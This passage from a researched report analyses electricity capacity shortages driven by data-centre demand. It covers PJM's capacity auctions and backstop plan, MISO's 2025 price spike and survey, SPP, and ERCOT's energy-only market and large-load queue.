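Even with a higher cap, each auction would set the price for only one year, while a gas plant takes several years to build and decades to pay off. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites PJM's own conclusion, from May 2026, that its present market can't secure enough capacity because of this one-year commitment. An investor must guess what the rules will be in the 2030s, and those rules have been changing about every six months. Analysts at the bank Jefferies expect the next reforms to bring prices down. An investor who agrees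 with them will not build a plant because of one auction at $325, and probably not because of one at $555.

The industry groups agree that too little is being built but disagree about why. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent power producers, says those producers responded to the 2024 price by proposing tens of gigawatts of projects, and it blames permits, connection delays and unstable policy for holding them up. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, says the market rewards plant owners without attracting supply. Both have money at stake. Constellation Energy, the largest seller to report its results, will earn about $2.2 billion for the 2028/29 delivery year, nearly all of it from existing plants. Utilities would earn a regulated profit on new plants if states let them build.

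Offers from customers willing to cut their demand also fell, by 277 MW. Slow construction can't explain that drop, because cutting demand takes no turbines and little time. Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, told Utility Dive that a decline in such a cheap resource at such a high price meant something wasn't working.

### How much of the shortage comes from data centres

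PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the cost of data centres by running each auction twice, once with the actual forecast and once without demand from data centres. It attributes the difference in total cost to data centres. For the July 2026 auction, the difference was $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total cost. S&P Global (2026) cites an estimate of $9.33 billion for the July 2024 auction. The monitor's total so far is $29.4 billion, according to Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026), or nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the four auctions since prices jumped.

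The calculation gives a reasonable estimate of what customers would have paid if the data centres were not there and nothing else had changed. It does not show how much of the price increase is due to data centres and how much to the closure of old plants, and PJM has had plenty of both. Suppose a region becomes 5 GW short after 10 GW of data centres open and 10 GW of old plants close. If only one of these had happened, the region would have had a 5 GW surplus and a low price. A with-and-without calculation would therefore attribute the whole price increase to the data centres if it left them out, or to the closures if it left those out instead.

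Removing data centres would not bring back the prices of 2024/25 either. July's total would still have been $10.1 billion, more than four times what PJM paid for that year. The price floor could account for much of the gap, since the capacity PJM bought in July would have cost $8.8 billion even at the $175 floor. Still, the monitor has identified the growing part of the problem. Plant closures add to the shortage too, but data centres account for almost all the growth in PJM's forecast demand, and states can decide who pays to supply them.

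SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industries, instead blames PJM's reliability model, which it argues overstates how much capacity the region needs. SemiAnalysis sells a competing model, so it gains if readers lose confidence in PJM's. Its argument is still worth checking, because the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the reserve target. PJM's target was 14.9% for 2022/23 and 2023/24, and is now 20%. At the old target, the 14.7% margin PJM obtained for 2028/29 would have fallen short by only about 300 MW of rated capacity.

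That does not make the old target right. PJM argues for the higher one because gas plants can fail together, as they did in Winter Storm Elliott. A percentage of rated capacity also provides less protection as solar panels and wind farms replace coal plants. Critics have a stronger complaint about how much the results change from year to year. PJM's requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the last two auctions. About 1,290 MW of that came from higher forecast demand, and the other 2,320 MW from a change in the ratio that the model produces.

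Even this overstates the effect on the shortage, because the same change in ratings made existing plants count for more. Owners offered 528 MW more rated capacity in July than in the previous auction, but 3,447 MW more accredited capacity. Supply and the requirement rose together, so the gap between them barely changed. If SemiAnalysis is right, the mistake must be in the 20% margin. Nobody can tell from auction results whether that margin is wrong, because it depends on how often the region will have weather like Elliott's and how well gas plants will cope with it after the repairs and new rules that followed that storm.

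PJM's demand forecast is harder to defend. A piece in RTO Insider, a trade publication, argued that PJM had barely reduced the data-centre figures utilities gave it for the 2025 forecast, even though some of them reflected duplicate requests. In the second half of 2026 the utilities began to cut those figures themselves, which has disrupted PJM's plan for filling the gap.

### The backstop auction

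In January 2026 the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint statement of principles calling for a special auction to pay for new power plants, with 15-year commitments, and for PJM to keep the price cap. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) cites their support for the cap. Also in January, PJM's board ordered work on the special auction, known as the reliability backstop. The board first planned to hold the auction in 2027 but moved it up to September 2026. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, said that waiting would increase the risk to reliability, according to Acharya's *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September* (2026).

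PJM submitted its plan to FERC at the end of July. It would buy as much accredited capacity as the latest auction had fallen short by, 6,831 MW, less any new supply that data centres or states arranged for themselves. Contracts would run for up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. The longer term deals directly with the trouble investors have with one-year prices. Paying the higher price only to new capacity also makes the plan much cheaper than lifting the cap:

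$555 × 365 × 6,831 MW = $1.4 billion a year

Removing the cap would have cost $13.3 billion more in a single year, because existing plants would have received the higher price too.

The difficulty is who pays, because PJM can charge the utilities in each area but only states can decide how a utility divides the cost between households and data centres. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, noted that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers. Mills (2026), PJM's president, made the same point to state legislators in August. Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*, reported the advocate's warning that the backstop could leave customers with up to $562 million in long-term costs.

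FERC approved only part of the plan in late September because of concerns about how PJM would allocate the cost. PJM had planned to start accepting offers on September 30 but postponed the auction. FERC chair Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026).

PJM then revised the plan. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported a Jefferies estimate that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, down from about 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. In early November the revised backstop was still a proposal, and PJM had bought nothing through it.

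If the Jefferies figure is right, about nine-tenths of the shortfall that PJM announced in July was demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028/29. Some of that demand has probably been delayed rather than cancelled, in which case PJM will need the plants a year or two later. But PJM nearly signed contracts of up to 15 years based on a forecast that was cut about three months later.

In the Utility Dive article on the July results, Hoos warned that even a backstop that works could lead to an "intervention doom loop". A developer who expects another special auction at $555 has a reason to stay out of the ordinary one at $325. If enough developers wait, the ordinary auction falls short again and PJM has to hold another special one.

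### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM plans to hold its next regular auction, for the delivery year 2029/30, from December 9 to 15, 2026. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, almost 6 GW higher than for the year before, and a requirement of 158,712 MW. The reserve target has risen again, to 20.4% (PJM, 2026). The price cap is $337.83 and the price floor is $181.91.

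Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, began objecting in August. PJM was introducing stricter checks on utilities' data-centre forecasts but would not finish the new forecast until about February 2027, two months after the auction. The office's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) cited Exelon as an example of what PJM might find. The utility company had cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW in about half a year. The office asked PJM to adjust the auction if the evidence changed before December.

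Mills (2026) replied that this would not help customers. By PJM's rough estimate, the forecast would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the cap, so a modest correction would add uncertainty without saving them money.

The published figures support that reply. PJM has lowered its ratings for many plants since July, so the 149.2 GW of capacity it secured then would count as only about 146 GW now. If owners added no capacity, PJM would be roughly 12.7 GW short, and the forecast peak would have to fall by nearly 14 GW to close the gap. A reduction as large as the one that shrank the backstop would close only about half of it. Even closing the gap might not lower the price, since the 2026/27 auction reached the cap although it secured slightly more than PJM required.

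By November, eight state advocates' offices, from Illinois to New Jersey, wanted PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data-centre demand from the forecast. PJM's market monitor also wanted a delay, as Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). The monitor proposes buying capacity separately for data centres that don't have their own power contracts. It estimates that going ahead with the current forecast could cost customers an extra $5 billion to $10 billion.

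The lower half of that range is plausible if PJM removes enough demand to bring the price down to the floor. At the quantity PJM bought in July, a fall from the cap to the floor would save about $7.9 billion. To save $10 billion with the floor in place, PJM would also have to buy much less capacity. Mills and the monitor could both be right about the price, because Mills was answering a request to correct the forecast, while the monitor was estimating the effect of taking data centres out of it.

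In August, Mills told the legislators that existing customers should not pay more because of new large loads that bring no supply of their own, and that PJM would exclude those loads from the demand curve starting with this auction. The exclusion was part of a broader proposal, "connect and manage", under which PJM would cut power to such customers first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the proposal in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

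This helps explain why PJM now argues the other way. If it stops buying capacity for data centres but can't cut them off first, they will draw on the reserves that everyone else has paid for. Conboy refused the postponement on November 25 and said that removing the demand could leave PJM with less capacity and a less reliable grid. The advocates answer that a second auction, paid for by data centres, would buy the capacity the first one left out. Their plan would not worsen the shortfall, provided the second auction takes place and attracts enough sellers. The backstop's troubles are a reason to doubt that the second auction would happen quickly.

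The eight offices took their case to FERC on November 27. They argue that PJM can wait, because the delivery year does not begin until June 2029 and PJM held its recent auctions much closer to delivery. PJM has asked for delays before, including in October 2024. In its reply on November 30, PJM called the request a "sweeping change" that FERC could not reasonably resolve in an emergency case, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). It added that uncertainty about data centres was no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts, a claim that is hard to reconcile with a backstop target that may have shrunk by 90% in one autumn.

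Exelon has asked FERC for a more lasting change, in which PJM would hold each auction shortly before the delivery year, a design known as a "prompt" auction (Howland, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*, 2026). PJM would then know which data centres had opened, and customers would no longer pay for capacity to serve those that had not. But a developer can't build a plant in a few months, so a prompt auction would mostly pay existing plants, and new ones would need long-term contracts from elsewhere.

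Voltgrid News found no FERC ruling on the advocates' complaint as of November 30. Unless FERC steps in, PJM will open the auction on December 9 with the cap in place. The advocates warn that FERC may then be unable to undo the result by ordering refunds or a new auction.

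## The Midwest: the capacity price spike of 2025 and what followed

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid for about 45 million people in 15 states, from Minnesota to Louisiana, and in Manitoba, Canada. In April 2025 its capacity price for the summer jumped to $666.50 per megawatt-day, from $30 a year earlier. The new price was about twice PJM's price cap, but applied for only three months and to about a tenth of the region's demand.

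MISO holds its auction in April for the delivery year that starts on June 1, which is the "prompt" design that Exelon wants for PJM. MISO's price therefore reflects plants that already exist or are about to open. MISO also sets a separate requirement and price for each season.

In most MISO states, regulated utilities own their plants or buy capacity under contract, and state commissions approve their plans. *A Brief Review of MISO RBDC Implementation*, a presentation for Indiana's utility regulator, describes the auction as a "residual market" that covers whatever the utilities have not arranged themselves. According to MISO's *2025 PRA Results & Summer Readiness* (2025), about 90% of demand was protected from the 2025 price. If buyers for the other 10% paid the full price, they spent roughly $840 million on capacity for the summer.

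### Why the summer price reached $666.50

Until 2025, MISO bought a fixed amount of capacity regardless of price, so its demand curve was a vertical line. Most owners commit their plants without asking for a particular price. A small surplus therefore pushed the price close to zero, while a small deficit could raise it to the cost of a new plant.

In 2025 MISO switched to a sloping demand curve like PJM's. At the summer target of 135.2 GW, the curve's price was $846. Owners offered 137.8 GW, and MISO bought 137.6 GW of it at $666.50. According to *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025) by Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor, the old vertical curve would have produced a price of $20. That is below the 2024 price, so by that estimate the new curve explains the entire increase.

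MISO nevertheless presented the curve as a saving, calculating that 137.6 GW at $666.50 per MW-day cost $22.7 million a day less than 135.2 GW at $846. But both prices come from the new curve. At $20, the required 135.2 GW would have cost $2.7 million a day, compared with $91.7 million for the 137.6 GW at $666.50.

The better argument for the curve is that the old prices did not signal that the surplus was shrinking. MISO's summer surplus above its target fell from about 6.5 GW in 2023 to 4.6 GW in 2024, yet capacity cost only $30. In 2025 the surplus fell again, to 2.6 GW.

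That last fall came from a loss of supply. Utility Dive reported that the region gained 5.1 GW of new capacity and 1.2 GW from higher ratings, but lost 4.9 GW from lower ratings, 3.3 GW from plants that closed or suspended operation, and 0.9 GW of imports. The net loss of 2.8 GW was larger than the fall in the surplus because MISO had lowered its reserve target from 9.0% to 7.9%. Data centres were therefore not the main cause of the price spike.

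The price was also very sensitive to a few closures. Potomac Economics calculated that it would have been $472 if the owners of 1.6 GW of plants had waited until autumn to retire them. That extra supply, about 1% of the total, would have cut the price by 29%. The Department of Energy ordered Michigan's Campbell coal plant to stay open, but only after the auction.

### Lower prices in 2026

Prices fell in the next auction in every season except winter. The table lists prices in dollars per megawatt-day, with a range where they differed between parts of the region.

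| Season | 2025/26 | 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | $666.50 | $384.10–424.30 |
| Autumn | $74.09–91.60 | $33.92 |
| Winter | $33.20 | $35.97 |
| Spring | $69.88 | $7.61 |
| Average over the year | $212–217 | $116–126 |

MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that owners offered 142.6 GW for summer 2026, 4.8 GW more than in 2025. New plants added 5.6 GW, and imports and higher ratings added 2.3 GW, while retirements and lower ratings removed 3.1 GW. The requirement rose by 2.7 GW, so the surplus grew by about 2 GW, and MISO obtained a summer margin of 11.4% against a target of 7.9%. Prices were highest in the northern and central states, partly because the lines from the south could bring in only 1.9 GW.

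The surplus was back to its 2024 level of 4.6 GW, but the summer price in the north was 14 times as high as in 2024. The difference between MISO's prices before and after 2025 is mostly due to a change in the rules.

Developers must have started most of the new plants before the spike, since a year is rarely long enough to build one. The auction would also have given them little reason to start. At the average 2025/26 price, a plant earned about $79,000 per megawatt for the year, while MISO estimated the yearly cost of a new plant at $117,000 to $136,000 per megawatt before counting any earnings from energy. The payment fell to about $44,000 the next year. Utilities can still build because they recover the cost through customers' bills.

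Solar made up nearly 60% of the rated capacity that opened between the start of 2023 and mid-2026, according to Utility Dive. MISO counts a new solar farm at 50% of its rated output in summer and 5% in winter, so these farms did little to lower MISO's winter price. They would also have done little to lower PJM's price, because PJM's latest rating for solar is 7% for the whole year.

### The 2026 survey

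Every year MISO and the Organization of MISO States, which represents the region's regulators, ask utilities what they plan to build and how much demand they expect. In the 2026 survey, utilities planned to add an average of 15 GW of accredited summer capacity a year for five years, up from no more than 8.6 GW a year in the previous survey. The winter figure is 12.4 GW a year, according to Energy Central. T&D World's *Large-Load Interconnection Requests Surge Across Regional Power Grids* puts expected demand growth at 3.1% to 5.1% a year.

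If utilities carry out these plans, the region will have plenty of capacity. Utility Dive reported a projected surplus of 11.5 GW above the reserve target in summer 2028 and 39 GW in summer 2031. Those projections use demand forecasts from November 2025, and the surpluses are much smaller with the April 2026 forecasts.

They also require much faster construction. Demand growth of 3.1% to 5.1% would raise MISO's summer requirement by roughly 4 to 7 GW a year. New plants added 5.6 GW of accredited capacity in the 2026 auction. At that pace, new plants would roughly keep up with demand growth but leave little capacity to replace retiring plants.

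MISO expected 15 GW of new capacity to open during 2026, but only 3 GW had opened by the time of the survey. The most that opened in any of the previous three years was 10.6 GW, in 2025. The 3 GW and 10.6 GW are rated capacity, while the planned 15 GW is accredited capacity, so the gap between the 2025 total and the plan is even wider than it looks.

However, past surveys have underestimated spare capacity. OMS and MISO's *2024 OMS-MISO Survey Results* (2024) projected between a 2.7 GW deficit and a 1.1 GW surplus for summer 2025, but the actual surplus was 2.6 GW.

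### A fast track for urgent power plants

About 4 GW a year of the planned capacity depends on a temporary fast track, the Expedited Resource Addition Study. It lets selected plants that meet an urgent need go ahead without waiting in MISO's ordinary connection queue, which held 192 GW of projects in March 2026. FERC approved the fast track in July 2025 in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2025).

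By March 2026 developers had proposed 53 projects with 27 GW of rated capacity, according to RTO Insider's *MISO* (2026). Gas made up 72% of that capacity, storage 16%, and solar and wind the rest. MISO had cleared or was ready to clear 11 GW, and it expected the first plants to open in 2028.

Beth Soholt of the Clean Grid Alliance, which promotes renewable energy, questioned how the preference for gas fitted MISO's "all of the above" approach. Clean Wisconsin's *Petition For Review* (2025) challenges FERC's approval in court. The ordinary queue is also getting faster, which weakens the case for a special route. MISO finished the first round of studies for its 2025 applicants in 54 business days.

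The fast track is only for power plants. Large customers can use a separate process, in which MISO reviews urgent transmission projects before its regular yearly plan. By December 2025 MISO had identified 63 such projects, which would serve 12.8 GW of new demand. One would connect a 1,000 MW customer at Pontoon Beach, Illinois, near St. Louis. MISO (2025) lists a new $102.2 million substation for the site, due on December 1, 2028. A load that size would be typical of a very large data centre, but MISO calls it only a "load addition".

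The substation will deliver power to the customer but will not generate any. If the project is on time, its demand will begin at about the same time as the first fast-track plants start running. A delay to those plants would then reduce the reserve for everyone in the region. MISO plans to set reliability requirements for large loads when they connect, and said in March that it might file a proposal with FERC in late 2026.

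### Why NERC and Goldman Sachs are more worried

NERC has twice rated MISO at high risk and then softened its view. The first high-risk rating came in its 2024 long-term assessment, which showed a possible shortage at an ordinary summer or winter peak within five years. Utility Dive reported that David Patton, president of Potomac Economics, told a FERC conference in June 2025 that he did not think the numbers were accurate.

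According to RTO Insider, the error arose because NERC calculated MISO's margin in accredited capacity but compared it with a requirement in rated capacity. Suppose a region with a 100 GW peak has 118 GW of rated capacity, which counts as 109 GW of accredited capacity. If it needs a margin of 17% in rated capacity or 8% in accredited capacity, it passes either test by one percentage point. But comparing its 9% accredited margin with the 17% requirement makes it appear eight points short.

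After correcting the mismatched data from MISO, NERC lowered the near-term rating to elevated risk. It still expected high risk between 2028 and 2031, depending on which plants opened and closed.

In its 2025 assessment, NERC again projected that high risk would begin in 2028, without counting the fast-track plants. State regulators objected, according to RTO Insider's *MISO States Dispute ‘High Risk’ Designation from NERC* (2026).

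The simulation for 2029 also assumes the closure of about 14 GW of plants that may stay open. With those plants closed, it projects 2.4 days of shortage a year, compared with the standard of 0.1. NERC notes that MISO chose this assumption, partly to "proactively send the right signals". MISO's officials have since complained about the rating, which this cautious assumption helped produce.

When NERC re-ran the assessment with about 25 GW of fast-track plants, MISO's risk was elevated in 2027, then normal until 2030. But NERC did not update the demand forecast or allow for late projects, T&D World reported. MISO now expects demand of more than 145 GW in 2030, compared with 139.6 GW in the assessment.

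On NERC's original figures, MISO would be about 5.5 GW short of its target in summer 2030. The higher forecast adds nearly 6 GW to the requirement, which by a rough calculation brings the shortfall to just over 11 GW. NERC expects the fast track to supply more than 20 GW of summer capacity by then, so a little over half of it would have to open on time to close the gap if nothing else changed. Keeping some of the older plants open would also reduce the shortfall.

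RTO Insider reported that 76 GW of plants in the region had approved connection agreements in March but had not been built, and that 42 GW of this was running at least three years late. Developers blamed permits, equipment shortages and sometimes the lack of a buyer for the power. Fast-track plants should have less trouble finding buyers because they serve an identified need, but more than three-quarters of them rely on gas and may have to wait for turbines or pipelines.

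Goldman Sachs's warning about the Mid-Continent covers the period to 2027, before any fast-track plants are due. The survey still shows a surplus of 4.6 to 12.7 GW, depending on the season, for the delivery year that begins in June 2027. Part of the disagreement is over the threshold for tight supply. MISO's summer margin of 11.4% is well above its own target but below Goldman's threshold of 15%, although MISO and Goldman may not count capacity in the same way.

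The rest depends on how quickly plants and data centres open. MISO expects about 6 GW of additional data-centre demand by 2027 and 14 GW by 2030. Goldman expects few new plants relative to demand, whereas the survey uses utilities' building plans with little adjustment.

### The Southwest Power Pool

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), to MISO's west, runs the grid across the central plains from North Dakota to Oklahoma and parts of Texas. It has no capacity auction and instead requires utilities to own or contract for enough plants. NERC projects a summer margin of 32.4% in 2026 and 22.6% in 2030, against a requirement of 19%, which leaves a surplus of about 7.4 GW in 2026 and 2.2 GW in 2030. NERC's simulations show no shortages in 2027 or 2029, but NERC rates the area at elevated risk because low wind could coincide with many plant failures.

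SPP is more concerned about winter, and has approved a required margin of 16% for summer 2026 and 36% for the following winter, rising to 17% and 38% in 2029. Its own fast track had attracted nearly 8 GW of gas plants, 2.2 GW of solar panels and 1.8 GW of batteries, none of which NERC counted. NERC's *2025 Long Term Reliability Assessment Presentation* (2026) lists separate SPP processes for very large loads and for assessing generation linked to them. If the gas plants open on time, SPP will have considerably more room for data centres in 2030 than its projected margin suggests.

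## Texas: fast building in a market without capacity payments

ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs the grid for more than 27 million customers, according to Butler's *ERCOT Operations* (2026). Its links to neighbouring grids can bring in only about 1.2 GW, so plants in its territory must meet nearly all its demand. ERCOT holds no capacity auction, but developers added 10.8 GW of plants and batteries in the seven months to mid-May 2026. PJM bought 525 MW of new capacity in its July auction, with its capacity price at the cap. Only part of the difference arises because the Texas figure is rated capacity and PJM's is accredited capacity.

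### How a plant earns its fixed costs

ERCOT sets a new price at each location every five minutes. The price is usually close to the fuel cost of the most expensive plant running, but it can rise to a cap of about $5,000 per MWh when supply is tight. Texas regulators lowered the cap from $9,000 after Winter Storm Uri in 2021.

Competition between plant owners could keep prices near fuel cost even when the grid has almost no reserves left. ERCOT therefore adds a payment that grows as reserves shrink. Until December 2025 the formula was roughly:

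added payment = chance of running out of reserves × (value of lost load − energy price)

Regulators put the value of lost load, or what an outage costs customers, at $5,000 per MWh. If the energy price was $100 and the chance of running out was 10%, ERCOT added 10% of the $4,900 difference, or $490, and plants received $590. In December 2025 ERCOT began buying energy and reserves together, with a separate demand curve for each type of reserve. The effect is similar. When reserves are scarce, their price rises, and the energy price rises too because a plant can sell either one.

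Suppose a gas peaker costs $120,000 per megawatt each year before fuel, and its fuel costs $30 per MWh. In a fairly tight year it might earn:

| Hours | Price per MWh | Profit over fuel | Earnings per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $80 | $50 | $20,000 |
| 20 | $5,000 | $4,970 | $99,400 |

The total is $119,400, which almost covers the fixed cost, and five-sixths of it comes from the 20 hours at the cap. In a mild year with no such hours, the owner earns $20,000 and loses $100,000. An investor has to believe that supply will be tight often enough over the plant's life, and that regulators will let prices rise when it is.

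Regulators also limit what plants can earn in an extreme year. ERCOT keeps a running total of a model peaker's profits. Once the total passes three times the yearly cost of a new plant, ERCOT lowers the price cap for the rest of the year (Newell, Thompson and colleagues, *ERCOT CONE Workshop*, 2025). For the invented peaker the threshold would be $360,000, which it would reach after about 72 hours at $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

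### Why shortage payments almost disappeared

The table gives the added payments for five years, from *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (2026) by Jeff McDonald, who leads ERCOT's independent market monitor, part of Potomac Economics. The last column multiplies the hours by the average payment to show roughly what a plant running in all of those hours received.

| Year | Hours with a payment | Average payment per MWh | Earnings per MW |
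|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | $91.75 | $56,000 |
| 2022 | 1,458 | $36.90 | $54,000 |
| 2023 | 773 | $12.12 | $9,400 |
| 2024 | 161 | $11.07 | $1,800 |
| 2025 | 57 | $2.26 | $130 |

Ordinary energy prices were also low. The total cost of power fell from $70 to $34 per MWh in 2024, according to McDonald's *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) 2024 State of the Market Report* (2025). In 2025 natural gas cost 61% more, but the total cost of power rose by only 13.8% as ERCOT relied less on its most expensive plants.

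The main reason is that solar panels and batteries have doubled the reserves that can respond quickly. These averaged about 5 GW between 2016 and 2022 and more than 11 GW in 2025. In the earlier period they fell below 3 GW for 30 to 160 hours a year, but they have not since 2023. Cooler weather also helped. ERCOT's *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* (2025) attributes the fall in summer prices since 2023 to both higher supply and lower temperatures.

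Solar output disappears as people come home in the evening, so batteries matter most after sunset. They charge when power is cheap and sell it back when it is expensive, which narrows the price gap they profit from. Batteries supplied a record 9.7 GW on December 23, 2025 (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT also publishes the chance that it will have to declare an emergency on each month's peak day. The highest hourly figure for January fell from 8.5% in 2025 to 1.4% in 2026 (ERCOT, 2025).

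McDonald argues that ERCOT is also holding prices down by keeping more reserves than it needs. Since Uri, ERCOT has ordered extra plants to run and raised the amount of reserves it buys. ERCOT says it needs them because wind and solar output varies and batteries run out. McDonald replies that these problems would have caused more shortages, but shortages have become much rarer. Plants that ERCOT orders to run push down the prices that are supposed to fund investment in new ones.

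At 2025 prices, nobody would build a peaker to earn shortage payments. The market should work this way during a surplus, when another peaker has little value. The risk is that prices stay low until demand arrives and investors then need several years to respond.

### What developers have built

Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives about 23 GW of new capacity for 2024 and 2025. ERCOT's own figures for 2025 vary. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, put additions since the previous winter at about 11 GW in his *CEO Update* (2025), whereas its annual report (2026) gives more than 16 GW for the year. The counts probably use different dates and include projects at different stages of completion.

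The first column below comes from Vegas's *CEO Update* (2026) and covers October 15, 2025 to May 15, 2026. The other two come from ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) for November. The last column shows the output ERCOT expected at 7 p.m. on the peak day, before allowing for breakdowns and maintenance at gas, coal and nuclear plants.

| Type | Added in seven months | In operation | Expected at 7 p.m. |
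|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 4.9 GW | 21.0 GW | 7.9 GW |
| Solar | 4.2 GW | 40.2 GW | 0 |
| Wind | 0.1 GW | 40.7 GW | 16.7 GW |
| Gas and diesel | 1.5 GW | 70.0 GW | 55.6 GW |
| Coal | none | 13.7 GW | 12.7 GW |
| Nuclear | none | 5.3 GW | 5.1 GW |

By the same measure, the 10.8 GW of additions would supply at most about 3.4 GW at 7 p.m. in November, with 1.9 GW from batteries and up to 1.5 GW from gas and diesel.

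State loans, rather than market prices, brought in most of the new gas capacity. About 900 MW of the roughly 1,200 MW came from projects backed by the Texas Energy Fund, which offers low-interest loans. A year earlier, ERCOT's gas capacity had fallen by 366 MW because of retirements and lower ratings. Texas is also adding other payments for reliable supply. From December 2027, a "firming" programme will reward new plants that perform in designated hours and penalise those that fall short, according to ERCOT (2026).

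Developers can connect plants quickly partly because ERCOT requires less of them beforehand. It studies whether a plant can join the grid safely and what nearby equipment the plant needs, then cuts the plant's output later if lines elsewhere reach their limits. In PJM, a developer that wants to sell a plant's capacity must show that its power can reach customers across the region when the grid is under stress, and may first have to wait and pay for distant upgrades. ERCOT has no capacity market, so it needs no such test, and Texas customers pay for most upgrades to the wider transmission network.

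The owner takes the risk of congestion instead. On March 18, 2026, when renewable plants supplied a record 87% of the grid's power, ERCOT was holding back 2.2 GW of wind and solar output, according to Woodfin's *System Operations Update* (2026). Some owners decide the risk is too high. S&P Global's *Texas power market adds almost 1.7 GW of capacity in November* (2025) reports that developers cancelled 2.3 GW of projects that month as battery profits fell.

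### A queue of 474 GW

Requests from large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. By June 2026 they had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026), a presentation to state senators. That is more than seven times EPRI's medium estimate of the average power all American data centres will draw in 2030.

Very little of this demand exists yet. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that only 5.9 GW of large loads were running in April 2026, and that 321 GW of requests had no studies. Data centres' actual demand rose by 15.5% between January 2025 and January 2026, according to a second *System Operations Update* by Woodfin (2026). That growth would be less than 1 GW even if data centres accounted for all 5.9 GW.

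Electricity use across the whole ERCOT grid rose by 5.7% in 2025, and the grid set a new peak demand record in August 2026, according to Wilden's *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (2026). Peaks understate how much power customers want, because some cut back when power is expensive. ERCOT estimates that the peak on August 18, 2025 would have been 88.5 GW without cuts of up to 3.2 GW by cryptocurrency miners and 1.5 GW by industrial customers.

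ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, approved a combined study called Batch Zero for loads of at least 75 MW. It will give each project a yearly allowance from 2028 to 2032 and identify the lines that Texas needs to serve them all. To stay in, a developer must post $50,000 per megawatt as security, and ERCOT can ask for evidence such as land agreements and equipment orders. By late July, ERCOT had sorted the requests as follows:

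| Status | Projects | Requested demand |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load, from existing studies | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, but base load or allowance undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for a yearly allowance | 127 | 114 GW |
| Left out, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 GW |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The eligible 205 GW is still implausible as a forecast for 2030, at more than twice EPRI's high estimate for the entire country. The 65 GW of base load alone is about what Goldman expects all American data centres to draw in 2027. Projects will draw less than they request and some will open after 2030, but these factors can't account for a gap this large. Batch Zero has removed the weakest requests, and a stricter test follows the study, when developers must sign agreements and pay or lose their place.

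### Forecasts that ERCOT itself rejects

ERCOT forecasts that summer peak demand will rise from 94.2 GW in 2026 to 120.9 GW in 2028, according to Texas RE's *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026). Forecast demand at 9 p.m., when there is no solar power, rises slightly more, from 81.4 GW to 108.3 GW. To supply another 27 GW at that hour within two years, evening capacity would have to grow more than twice as fast as it did in the seven months to May 2026.

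Utilities then submitted even higher figures. The resulting forecast implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its electricity production in six years, and ERCOT said the forecast was wrong, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). ERCOT asked the commission to let it use the loads in Batch Zero instead. It also asked to skip its May 2026 report on reserves, because a margin calculated from the utilities' figures would have meant little.

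The previous report has the same weakness. *December ERCOT Report Warns Solar Growth But Lower Reserves*, from the commercial site Power Choice Texas, says that ERCOT's December 2025 figures put the reserve margin below 12% by 2027 and possibly below zero in 2028. A negative margin at the forecast peak would mean routine blackouts if all the demand appeared, but many of the customers counted in the forecast would not be able to connect.

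Similarly, the consultancy Ascend Analytics calls the projected growth "unrealistic and impossible", according to Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT’s projected load growth ‘unrealistic and impossible’, Ascend Analytics says*. Wilden reports that the firm expects more than 80% of new large loads seeking connection to lack matching generation in 2030. But 20% of the queue is still about 95 GW, more than ERCOT's peak in 2025, so the estimate would still allow very large growth. CenterPoint, the Houston utility, expects a more modest 50% growth in demand by the end of 2029 and thinks 14 GW of its requests will qualify for Batch Zero, according to Walton's *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (2026).

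### Senate Bill 6 and the governor's audit

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to discourage speculative grid connection requests and protect other customers in an emergency. It applies mainly to loads of 75 MW or more. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that it controls the site and provide financial security. The developer must also tell the utility if it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one.

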